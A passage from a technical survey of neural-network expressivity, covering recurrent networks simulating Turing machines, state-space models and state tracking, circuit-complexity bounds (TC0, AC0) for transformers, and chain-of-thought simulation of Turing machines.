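| Push 1 | 0 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| Push 1 | 3/16 + 3/4 | 15/16 | 0.33 |
| Push 0 | 15/64 + 1/4 | 31/64 | 0.133 |
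| Read | σ(31/16 − 2) = σ(−1/16) = 0 | | |
| Pop 0 | 31/16 − 1 | 15/16 | 0.33 |
| Read | σ(15/4 − 2) = σ(7/4) = 1 | | |
| Pop 1 | 15/4 − 3 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| Read | σ(3 − 2) = 1 | | |
| Pop 1 | 3 − 3 | 0 | 0 |

In base 4, q is below 1/2 if the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1. In ordinary binary, the stacks 1000 and 0111 would become 1/2 and 7/16, and longer stacks of this kind would be even closer, so no unit with fixed weights could always tell them apart.

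The network must also select the right operation at each step. Jordan Pollack had earlier designed a universal network in which units multiply their inputs, and he conjectured that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag used σ as a switch instead. Suppose that a control bit c is 1 when the machine pops bit b and 0 when it leaves the stack alone. The new value is

σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

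If c = 1, the first term is 4q − 2b − 1 and the second is 0, because q is less than 1. If c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q. Similar units compute the machine's next state. Four updates of the network simulate one step of the machine, and 1,058 units are enough for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduced the number of units to 886 and simulated the machine in real time.

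### Real weights and limited precision

If the weights may be any real numbers, a network can solve problems that no computer program can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, showed that a single irrational weight is enough. Its infinitely many digits can encode one circuit for every input length. Given n bits, the network reads the digits until it finds the circuit for length n, then simulates that circuit. In polynomial time, such networks solve exactly the problems that non-uniform circuits of polynomial size can solve, and in exponential time they can recognise every language.

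This extra power comes entirely from the information in the weight, and it disappears if the weight has a fixed number of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a computation of T steps needs only a number of bits proportional to T, because each step multiplies earlier rounding errors by at most a constant factor.

Limited precision also makes it impossible to simulate a Turing machine in general. Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits of q, so a number with 16 binary digits after the point can store eight bits, and pushing a ninth loses the oldest. If N units store p bits each, the network has at most 2^(Np) states and is again a finite automaton. The encoding is also sensitive to noise, since every pop multiplies an existing error by four. The simulation further assumes that the network can keep running long after the last input symbol, because the simulated machine may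 need to.

### Counting

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, dropped both assumptions. They studied networks with finite precision whose computation time is proportional to the length of the input. Many researchers then regarded two popular designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), as almost equivalent. Their central updates are

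LSTM: cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ  GRU: hₜ = zₜ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) gₜ

where f, i and z are "gates" between 0 and 1 that depend on the input and the previous output, and g is a new value between −1 and 1. If both of its gates are 1, the LSTM adds g to the old value, so it can count up and down. The GRU takes a weighted average of the old value and g, so the result never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

An LSTM can recognise a string of 0s followed by equally many 1s by counting up for each 0 and down for each 1. In experiments, trained LSTMs reserved particular cells for counting, while GRUs did not. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) accordingly treats LSTMs as provably more expressive than simple recurrent networks, and GRUs as only as powerful as simple recurrent networks in some ways.

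Weiss and colleagues found that recurrent networks of ReLU units can also count, whereas *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that at finite precision these networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata. The two claims use different definitions of finite precision. Counting without limit requires infinitely many states, but a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many. In practice the distinction matters little, since 24 bits are enough to count to 16 million.

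### Experiments on the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton. The levels above require a stack, then a tape about as long as the input, then an unlimited tape. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022) tested how well this ranking predicts what networks learn. It trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on strings longer than those in training. The tasks included parity, which is regular, reversing a string, which requires a stack, and writing a string out twice, which requires a tape.

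Simple recurrent networks generalised on regular tasks, and LSTMs also generalised on tasks that can be solved by counting. Transformers failed on parity. Networks with an added stack or tape, trainable by gradient descent, solved tasks higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. For some of the other designs, more training data did not improve performance on longer strings, even when the network fitted its training data perfectly. These results apply to the designs available in 2022, when they answer without first generating intermediate text. Later researchers reused several of the tasks to test changes to the recurrent update.

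### The return of recurrence

By 2022, transformers had largely displaced recurrent networks in language modelling, partly because they process all positions of a training text at once. A recurrent network with a non-linear update must work through the text symbol by symbol. Attention has a different cost, since it compares every token with all earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as S4 and Mamba, are designed to avoid both costs. Their state follows

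hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

where Aₜ is called the transition matrix. Two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form, whose transition matrix is the product A₂A₁. A parallel machine can therefore merge neighbouring updates in a logarithmic number of rounds, just as it can merge instructions in a list of permutations. Non-linear functions remain between the layers, where they do not prevent this merging. The state also carries information from token to token without writing it as text, which makes recurrence a possible obstacle to reading a model's reasoning.

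It seemed natural that a model with a state would be better than a transformer at state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the common designs have no such advantage in principle. Starting from a zero state, the recurrence expands to

hₜ = Σⱼ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ xⱼ

so the difficulty lies in the products of transition matrices. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step, and the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, meaning that all entries off the diagonal are zero, so multiplying them only requires multiplying the corresponding numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product at logarithmic precision, and they can also compute the sum and the operations between layers. With a fixed number of layers, these models therefore stay in TC0, as transformers do. They cannot compose permutations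 of five objects at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

The restriction applies to some familiar tasks, such as working out the final position of a chess game. If the record gives only the starting and target squares of each move, this is as hard as composing permutations of five objects. In the proof, a black rook and four black queens stand for the objects. Two of them can swap places in six moves, with a white piece moving back and forth between those moves. Any list of permutations therefore translates into a list of legal chess moves, ignoring the rule about repeated positions.

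Merrill and colleagues then trained networks on the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. For comparison, they used addition modulo 60, where order does not matter, and another set of 60 operations where order matters but TC0 circuits suffice. A one-layer non-linear recurrent network learned all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both tasks where order matters. Since TC0 circuits can solve one of those two tasks, membership in TC0 does not guarantee that such a model can express or learn the solution. S4 and Mamba usually needed no more layers than the transformer, and often fewer, so recurrence helped them approximate state tracking.

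A small change, letting the transition matrix be any function of the current symbol, removes the theoretical limit. One layer can then use a permutation matrix for each instruction and multiply the matrices to get the final order. Such a layer learned all three tasks too, and a parallel machine can still combine its updates. But it needs a full matrix for every token, and Merrill and colleagues left open whether that is practical in a large language model.

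### Why the sign of an eigenvalue matters

Most linear recurrent networks could not even compute parity. In a simple case, the state is a single number, hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b, where a and b depend on the current bit, and the input is all 1s. If a is between 0 and 1, the state settles towards a fixed value. If a is exactly 1, the state grows or shrinks steadily until it reaches the limit of the number format. In both cases, the state eventually stops changing at finite precision, while the parity changes with every additional 1.

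Letting a be negative solves the problem. If a = −1 and b = 1 when the input is 1, and a = 1 and b = 0 when it is 0, the state flips between 0 and 1 whenever a 1 arrives, as parity requires.

For a matrix, the corresponding numbers are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that diagonal models with only positive factors cannot compute parity. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended this to all linear recurrent networks of finite precision and finitely many layers. If no eigenvalue is negative or complex, the first layer's output on a string of 1s eventually becomes constant. The next layer then receives a constant input, so its output eventually becomes constant too. The designs then in use had eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Grazzi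 and colleagues replaced each factor s with 2s − 1, which widens the range to −1 to 1 without extra computation and keeps the state from growing out of control.

Real eigenvalues are still not enough for counting modulo 3. On a constant input, they let the state alternate between two values but not cycle through three. A 120-degree rotation returns the state to its starting point after three steps, but its eigenvalues are complex, so no real diagonal matrix can produce it.

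### Products of reflections

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, has transition matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is a vector of length 1. Its state is a table of values stored under keys. With β = 1, the matrix erases the value stored under the key k, and the network then writes a new one. Increasing β to 2 makes the matrix a reflection, which reverses the state along the direction k and has an eigenvalue of −1. If k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, this reflection swaps the first two entries of the state.

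A single reflection can thus carry out "swap the first two" in the earlier example with five objects. "Move the first to the end" moves all five objects and takes four swaps, and so four reflections. Grazzi and colleagues proved that one layer whose matrices are products of four reflections can compose any permutations of five objects. They also proved that a network with enough layers, using matrices that are products of this kind, can recognise every regular language, although the number of layers their construction needs may be exponential in the number of the automaton's states. Two reflections also make a rotation, which allows a layer to count modulo 3.

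They tested the change on tasks from the Chomsky-hierarchy experiments, training the models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Model | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | (none) | 0.022 | 0.031 |
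| sLSTM (non-linear recurrence) | (none) | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba's low score on modular arithmetic fits the theory, since its matrices are diagonal. On lists of swaps of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task completely, while a five-layer one with the original range generalised only slightly beyond the training length. On arbitrary permutations, every model failed before sequences reached 30 instructions. Spreading each permutation over four tokens gives DeltaNet four reflections per permutation, and a five-layer model then performed well up to about 50 permutations. In language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the wider range left general performance about the same but improved predictions on code and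 mathematics.

*DeltaProduct* (2025) builds these repeated updates into the layer. The network updates its state several times per token, so the transition matrix becomes a product of several DeltaNet matrices. The number of updates is adjustable, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to it. Looped transformers similarly add serial steps by reapplying whole layers.

Linear updates are less suited to uncertain information, a problem examined in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). When every instruction is certain, a state of four numbers can track the order of five objects. If a swap happens only with some probability, a complete description needs a probability for each of the 120 orders. If the text then reveals which object is in third place, only 24 orders remain possible, and their probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. The scaling factor depends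 on the current state, so a linear update cannot apply it, and the stored numbers shrink with every such revelation.

### Recall and hybrids with attention

A better update rule does not enlarge a recurrent layer's state. To repeat an arbitrary string of n bits, a network must be able to store n bits. Linear attention, which leaves out the exponential in the softmax, needs only two running sums over earlier tokens: a matrix of d² numbers and a vector of d numbers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) therefore treats it as a recurrent layer with a state of d² + d numbers. With d = 128 and 16 bits per number, one head stores about 264,000 bits, however long the text is. Softmax attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier position, so its memory grows with the text.

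Repeated lookups are also difficult for recurrent networks. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which the network finds the previous occurrence of a symbol, takes the symbol that followed it, and repeats this k times. Each lookup leads back to text that a recurrent network has already read. They proved that recurrent models, including Mamba, must be very large to solve the task, whereas the number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of k.

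Hybrid language models combine many recurrent layers with a few layers of softmax attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves, assuming standard conjectures of complexity theory, that the combination can do more than either part alone. Its example is state-based recall, in which the network must track a changing position and then output the item stored there. A program poses this problem when it repeatedly swaps the values of several variables and then uses one of them to pick an entry from a list. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow the swaps, and a purely recurrent model cannot store an arbitrarily long list, but a hybrid can do both. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary text and hypothesizes that recurrent layers help most where a prediction depends on ordered updates.

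According to *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), recall over long distances in trained hybrids depends disproportionately on a small set of softmax-attention layers, and recurrent mechanisms can replace most of the others with little loss. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear-attention layers also take part in retrieval. Early ones re-encode each token's identity, and others compute the query that softmax attention uses to search the text. Removing the layers that compute the query would break retrieval even if every softmax-attention layer remained.

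## What attention can compute in a single pass, 2020 to 2026

Each layer of a transformer can search the whole text, but the number of layers limits how many searches can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Since 2020, researchers have worked out which operations one layer can perform and which problems no fixed number of layers can solve.

### The operations of a layer

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collected hand-built weights for the operations on which most proofs rely. One of them looks up a value by its position. Suppose that a position holds the number q and needs the value stored at position q. Its query is (q, 1), and the key at each position j is (2j, −j²). Leaving out the constant factor 1/√m, the score is

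2qj − j² = q² − (q − j)²

which is highest at j = q and at least 1 lower everywhere else.

Softmax gives every position some weight, so it only approximates a look-up of the highest-scoring position. If the highest of n scores leads the next by γ, the weights differ from those of a perfect look-up by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total. Multiplying the query by a constant greater than 1 increases the lead. A lead of ln(8n), which is about 9 for 1,000 positions and 16 for a million, keeps the error at or below 1/4, and the feed-forward network can then round a retrieved bit to the correct value.

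Keys can also represent symbols. If every symbol has its own vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. These vectors need as many entries as there are symbols. With nearly perpendicular vectors, the number of entries only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of symbols.

Position i fetches the preceding symbol using the look-up by position with q = i − 1. Combining this with a look-up by symbol gives an induction head, which predicts that a symbol will be followed by whatever followed it last time. In the first layer, every position copies the preceding symbol. In the second, the last position attends to the latest position whose copied symbol matches the last symbol in the sequence, and reads the symbol there. After A C A B D A C D C A, the induction head predicts C, because C followed the previous A.

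Attention can also average, and therefore count. Two layers of averaging can check whether brackets match. Each opening bracket gets the value 1 and each closing bracket −1, and the first layer computes the running average at each position. For the string `())(`, these averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The last is 0 because the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, but the third is negative because a bracket closed before it had opened. The feed-forward network computes ReLU(−z) of each average z, which is positive only where z is negative, and the second layer averages the results. The brackets match if both the second layer's average and the last running average are 0.

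The feed-forward network supplies Boolean logic and comparisons at each position. For exclusive-or, it needs two units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Any other function of m bits takes at most 2ᵐ units, one for each possible combination of bits. Two units can also use a bit p to select one of two numbers x and y from 0 to 1, since ReLU(p + x − 1) + ReLU(y − p) equals x if p is 1 and y if p is 0.

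Comparisons are only approximate. The expression [ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − ε)]/ε is 0 if z is zero or less, 1 if z is at least ε, and a fraction in between. When z is the difference between two counts divided by the input length n, a positive z can be as small as 1/n, so the tolerance ε must shrink as the input grows.

### A program for parity

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned these operations into a small programming language called RASP. Its `select` instruction compares a key at every position with a query at every position, which yields a yes-or-no table of the positions to attend to. Then `aggregate` averages a value over the selected positions, while `selector_width` counts them. According to *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, a `select` followed by an `aggregate` roughly corresponds to attention, and operations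 on single positions correspond to feed-forward layers.

The following program computes parity. The input begins with a start symbol at position 0.

```
ones   = selector_width(select(tokens, "1", ==))
odd    = indices % 2
answer = aggregate(select(indices, ones, ==), odd)
```

The first line counts the 1s, and the second marks every odd-numbered position. The last line looks up the position whose number equals the count and checks whether it is marked.

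In a transformer, this takes two layers. The embedding step supplies each position's number j, its square, and the mark for odd positions. Let N be the number of positions, including the start symbol, and c the number of 1s. In the first layer, one head averages the bits, which gives c/N. A second head averages a mark that only the start symbol carries, which gives 1/N. In the second layer, the last position uses the query (c/N, 1/N) with the keys (2j, −j²), so the score of position j is (2cj − j²)/N. On the string 10110, N is 6 and c is 3:

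| Position j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 5/6 | 8/6 | 9/6 | 8/6 | 5/6 |
| Mark for odd positions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Position 3 has the highest score, and its mark is 1, so the parity is odd. That score exceeds the next highest by only 1/N. Hard attention still selects the right position at every length, but softmax with a fixed multiplier does so only up to a chosen maximum length.

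RASP would also accept the shorter `ones % 2`, because it permits any operation on a single position. A feed-forward network could not compute this at every length. Parity alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises, but a ReLU network of fixed size can produce only a fixed number of straight pieces. The look-up avoids the problem by reading the answer from the position vectors. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a more restricted version of RASP for decoders, which are transformers in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

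A RASP program also indicates how many layers and heads a task needs. In the experiments in *Thinking Like Transformers*, these estimates helped predict the numbers that trained transformers required. But the existence of a program does not show that a transformer will learn it in training. The small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained did not learn parity even on eight-bit strings.

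### Hard attention and AC0

Michael Hahn published the first limits on transformers in 2020. He proved that transformers with unique hard attention, where each head attends to exactly one position, cannot compute parity for strings of every length. His proof resembles Furst, Saxe and Sipser's proof for circuits. He fixes some of the input bits so that the heads in the first layer almost always select fixed positions. Each vector then depends on only a few free bits, so he can remove the layer and repeat the argument. After the last layer, the output depends on a bounded number of bits, but parity depends on every bit.

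Hahn's second result covers softmax attention. If the position vectors are bounded, the attention scores are too, so no position in a string of length n can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention. Flipping one bit therefore changes the vector at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n. This remains true after any fixed number of layers if every other operation magnifies changes by at most a constant factor. Since flipping a bit reverses the parity, the network's outputs for "odd" and "even" must get closer as the strings get longer.

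This second result still allows a correct answer by a tiny margin. The program for parity does not meet its assumptions, because j and j² grow without limit. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many proofs omit, can also get around the result. It divides a vector by its own spread, so it can enlarge a difference of 1/n to 1. Yang and colleagues explain that this works only without the small constant that software normally adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

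In 2022, Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved that transformers with unique hard attention recognize only languages in AC0. With one head per layer, the vector at a position after the first layer depends on two input symbols, its own and the one it attended to. After L layers it depends on at most 2ᴸ symbols and their positions. The number of different vectors a position can hold is therefore polynomial in the input length n, even if each number in the vector has unlimited precision. About log n bits are enough to identify each vector, and a circuit of AND and OR gates can store all comparisons between attention scores in tables of polynomial size.

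Kolaitis and Sengupta describe two results on the limits of such transformers. Barceló and colleagues showed that these transformers cannot recognise some AC0 languages. Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that decoders without position vectors recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that one can describe without the operation of unlimited repetition. These decoders therefore cannot recognise parity, which is regular but not star-free.

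### Simulating a layer with threshold gates

Softmax attention takes averages, which constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute. TC0 circuits also have majority gates, which let them count. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that these circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. The argument is easiest for a fixed-width network that uses fixed-point numbers with O(log n) bits, where n is the input length.

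Its main tool is a stored table. Like the two-layer threshold networks for Boolean functions, a table for b bits has one gate for each of the 2ᵇ possible inputs, here an AND, followed by an OR gate for each output bit. This has depth 2, not counting NOT gates. If b is a fixed multiple of log n, then 2ᵇ is a fixed power of n, so the table has polynomial size. The circuit simulates one layer as follows:

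1. The score sᵢⱼ depends only on the vectors at positions i and j. One table for each of the n² pairs computes all the scores at once (depth 2).
2. For each position i, the circuit finds the highest score. Tables compare the scores in pairs, an AND gate tests whether a score is at least as high as all the others, and two further levels of gates pass the winning score on (depth 5).
3. Tables subtract the highest score from each sᵢⱼ and compute the exponential, which then lies between 0 and 1 (depth 2).
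4. Threshold gates add up the n exponentials for each i. Ignoring the point, each exponential is a whole number. Gate t receives the bits of all n numbers, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on according to their place, and fires if the total is at least t. The total is exactly t if gate t fires and gate t + 1 does not. OR gates convert this into binary digits (depth 3).
5. Tables divide each exponential by the total and multiply the value vⱼ by the result (depth 2).
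6. Threshold gates add up these products, as in step 4 (depth 3).
7. One table for each position applies the output matrix, the feed-forward network and the additions to the residual vector (depth 2).

The depths add up to 19. Several heads can run in parallel without adding depth, so L layers become a circuit of depth 19L, apart from a few extra gates at the beginning and end. L does not depend on n, so the depth doesn't either. If the number of layers grew with the input, the depth would grow too, and the circuit would no longer be a TC0 circuit.

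The size of the circuit depends on p, the number of bits used for each number. The tables grow exponentially with p, and step 4 needs about n·2ᵖ threshold gates for each of the n positions. Both remain polynomial in n if p grows logarithmically with n. In 2025, David Chiang extended the bound to softmax transformers whose precision grows polynomially with n. Tables would be far too large at that precision, but TC0 circuits can do the arithmetic directly. Increasing precision within a single pass therefore cannot replace adding layers.

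With a fixed number of bits, even AND and OR gates are enough, because sums stop growing. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small number format that cannot represent 9, so 8 + 1 rounds to 8. Adding 1s one at a time in this format never gets past 8. Any 1s after the eighth don't change the sum, and a circuit can test for eight 1s with one AND gate for every set of eight positions. Ahvonen and colleagues proved that every floating-point format has such a cap if the numbers are added in increasing order.

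Limited precision lets transformers recognise some languages that they can't recognise with unlimited precision, but it also rules out others. Without position vectors, the limited-precision transformers that Ahvonen and colleagues studied can recognise texts with exactly five a's, but not texts with more a's than b's. With unlimited precision, also without position vectors, transformers can recognise the second language but not the first. This is because averaging gives the exact proportion of a's but not their number, so "aab" and "aabaab" give the same result.

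The bounds for fixed and logarithmic precision are tight if the width may grow polynomially with n, as Li and colleagues proved.

### What lies inside and outside TC0

TC0 contains many problems that look sequential. To sort a list of distinct numbers, a circuit counts for each number how many others are smaller. This count gives the number's place in the sorted list, so a second step can move all the numbers at once. A transformer can do the same with one layer that counts and one that looks up the number for each place. To multiply two n-bit numbers, a circuit forms n shifted copies of one of them, as in long multiplication, and adds them in constant depth.

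Division is harder because expanding 1/(1 − u) as 1 + u + u² + … seems to require repeated multiplication to compute the powers of u. The circuits avoid this by computing the remainders of each power after division by many small primes. Modulo each prime, discrete logarithms turn products into sums, which threshold gates can compute. Beame, Cook and Hoover published this method in 1986 for circuits of logarithmic depth. Other researchers then derived constant-depth threshold circuits from it, and William Hesse found uniform ones in 2001.

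Evaluating a Boolean formula with nested brackets and composing permutations of five objects are both complete for NC1, so neither is in TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1. Deciding whether a path joins every two points of a graph, known as graph connectivity, is complete for L, so TC0 circuits could solve it only if TC0 equalled L. Evaluating a circuit from a description of its gates is complete for P, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve it at every size in a single pass only if TC0 equalled P.

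### Lower bounds without conjectures

One can prove limits on a single layer without relying on any unproven conjecture, by counting the information that passes through its attention heads. Yang and colleagues note that one layer cannot act as an induction head, or check brackets, unless its size grows in proportion to the input length.

For the induction head, suppose that two people share the input. Alice chooses the symbols at the even positions, each a 0 or a 1. Bob fills the odd positions with blanks, apart from one marker. The last symbol is another marker, so the correct output is the bit that follows Bob's marker. To compute the attention at the last position, Bob needs only the weighted sum of Alice's values and the total of her weights for each head. She can calculate both without knowing where he put the marker, because the query comes from the last symbol. With H heads, m numbers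 per value and p bits per number, her message contains H(m + 1)p bits. Bob could have put the marker anywhere, so he must be able to recover all n/2 of her bits from the message. Therefore H(m + 1)p must be at least n/2.

The argument fails for two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions can depend on where the marker is. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu overcame this difficulty in 2024 and proved the first lower bound for multi-layer decoders that doesn't rely on a conjecture. In their task, the prompt lists the values of L functions, and the network must apply the functions one after another. They proved that, for every fixed L, a decoder with L layers needs a width that grows at least as fast as some positive power of n. With L + 1 layers, an exponentially smaller width is enough.

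The proof models the parts of the prompt as players in a game, where each player receives messages only from players earlier in the text. One round of the game corresponds to one layer. The proof shows that after every round, the messages so far do not distinguish between the inputs in some large sets, and that some of these inputs have different answers.

The result depends on the restriction to earlier positions. An encoder, in which each position can attend to every other position, solves the same task with exponentially fewer layers. A comparable lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in complexity theory because, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1.

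### Chains of look-ups

A chain of k look-ups can take fewer than k layers. Sanford and colleagues generalised the induction head to k hops. The string *b a e b c a b e b d e a* ends in *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the answer for one hop is *b*. The last *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the answer for two hops is *c*.

Their transformer solves k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so 11 layers are enough for 1,000 hops. After the first two layers, every position holds a pointer to the place one hop back. Each later layer doubles that distance, because every position follows its pointer and reads the pointer stored there. If k is not a power of two, the network also keeps a second pointer that combines the jumps needed to reach k, such as 8, 4 and 1 for 13 hops.

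This half of the result does not depend on a conjecture. One head per layer, constant width and logarithmic precision are sufficient. But the proof assumes that the feed-forward network, and the steps that compute queries, keys and values, can apply any function to the vector at a position, so it counts only the layers and not the computation within them.

The other half, that about log k layers are necessary, rests on a conjecture about parallel computers in which many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, these machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each. Sanford and colleagues proved that such machines can simulate a transformer with a constant number of rounds per layer, using one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens,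 and others to pass on the results. A transformer that solved k hops in far fewer than log k layers would therefore disprove the conjecture. The lower bound also requires the width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than k, and k to grow as a power of the input length with an exponent of at most 1/2.

The same simulation applies to graphs. If no two connected points are more than D steps apart, a transformer can identify all of a graph's connected components with a number of layers proportional to log D and a width that grows as a small power of the input length. Under the same conjecture, no transformer of limited width can do this with far fewer layers when D is large enough.

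The k-hop result seems to conflict with that of Chen, Peng and Wu, since following k hops takes log k layers, while composing functions takes about as many layers as there are functions. The order of the text explains the difference. In the k-hop task, each look-up leads to an earlier position, whose own pointer has already been computed, so the network can double its reach in each layer. In the composition task, the function needed next comes later in the prompt, so the entries of one function cannot attend to the next. An encoder can attend to later positions, so it can use the doubling method.

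Two common forms of attention that require less computation also lose the advantage. One replaces the full table of attention weights with a compressed approximation, and the other lets each token attend only to its neighbourhood and a few global tokens. Sanford and colleagues proved, without assuming a conjecture, that both need either k layers or a size that grows with N/k⁶.

They also trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 symbols and up to 16 hops. Four-layer models learned up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, which matches the formula. The trained models' attention patterns closely resembled the pointers in the hand-built construction.

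### Fixed models with a fixed context

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a deployed model has a fixed number of weights and a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. Every function on inputs up to a fixed length can be computed by an AC0 circuit that acts as a lookup table, so membership in TC0 does not rule out any particular behaviour of such a model. The circuits in the proofs are also impractically large. For vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, the table in the first step of the simulation would have 2^131,072 AND gates.

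The lower bounds can be just as far from practice. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per value and 16 bits per number, Alice's message can carry 66,048 bits, so the argument rules out a single-layer induction head only for inputs longer than 132,096 tokens. Chen, Peng and Wu's bound involves "some positive power of n", and the exponent may be very small.

The gap between TC0 and NC1 is especially narrow at realistic lengths because logarithms grow slowly. A transformer can compose permutations of five objects by repeated merging, with one round per layer. Each position looks one position back in the first layer, two in the next, then four, and so on. The feed-forward network has to handle 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations. Twenty such layers can compose about a million permutations, given enough precision to address the positions. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that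 this approach works for any finite automaton. The theorem that a fixed number of layers cannot compose permutations at every length therefore does not rule out a 100-layer model that does so at any length that occurs in practice.

Defenders of the theorems can point out that a lookup table is not realistic either. A table for lists of 100 permutations would need 120¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10²⁰⁸. A real model must use a method that works across many inputs, and the theorems describe how the resources for such a method grow with input length. This growth can appear even at short lengths. In Sanford and colleagues' experiments, one more layer doubled the number of hops the model could handle on strings of only 100 symbols. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers to track permutations over longer sequences.

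How much the objection matters therefore depends on the problem. If the doubling method applies, a few dozen layers are enough for almost any input that fits into the context window, and only training or width could be the limit. For P-complete problems, such as evaluating a circuit, nobody knows a method whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input length. If no such method exists, the number of layers could limit a single pass on much shorter inputs.

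## Written intermediate steps and external memory, 2019 to 2026

The number of layers limits how many dependent operations fit into a single pass. Output tokens get around this limit because each one is the result of all the layers and then returns to the first layer as input. With T written tokens, a chain of dependent operations can run through the layers T + 1 times. Tokens with fixed content, such as rows of dots, do not have this effect because they carry no result back to the first layer.

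A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Each token carries little information, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But attention can read any earlier token, so the text also serves as a memory that grows by one token with every step.

### Simulating a Turing machine

In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved that a transformer that reads back its own outputs can simulate any Turing machine. One encoder layer processes the input, and three decoder layers produce one output for each step of the machine. The transformer's width depends only on the machine, and a machine with 15 states and two symbols needs 49 numbers at each position.

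Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network packs the machine's tape into the digits of a number. The transformer does not store the current tape at all. Its outputs record what the machine did at each step, and the network works out the content of a cell from this history:

1. It adds up all head movements so far, which gives the cell where the machine is now.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the machine was on that cell.
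3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the machine has never been there, the cell still holds its original input symbol or a blank.

The feed-forward network then applies the machine's table of rules to the state and the symbol.

A machine can count upwards in binary using two states, "carry" and "return". In "carry", it changes a 1 to a 0 and moves left, or changes a 0 to a 1, moves right and switches to "return". In "return", it moves right without changing anything until it reaches a blank, then moves left and switches back to "carry". The table shows its first five steps, starting on the second cell of the tape 01.

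| Step | State | Cell | Last visit | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 2 | (input) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | carry | 1 | (input) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | return | 2 | step 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | return | 3 | (blank) | blank | blank | −1 |
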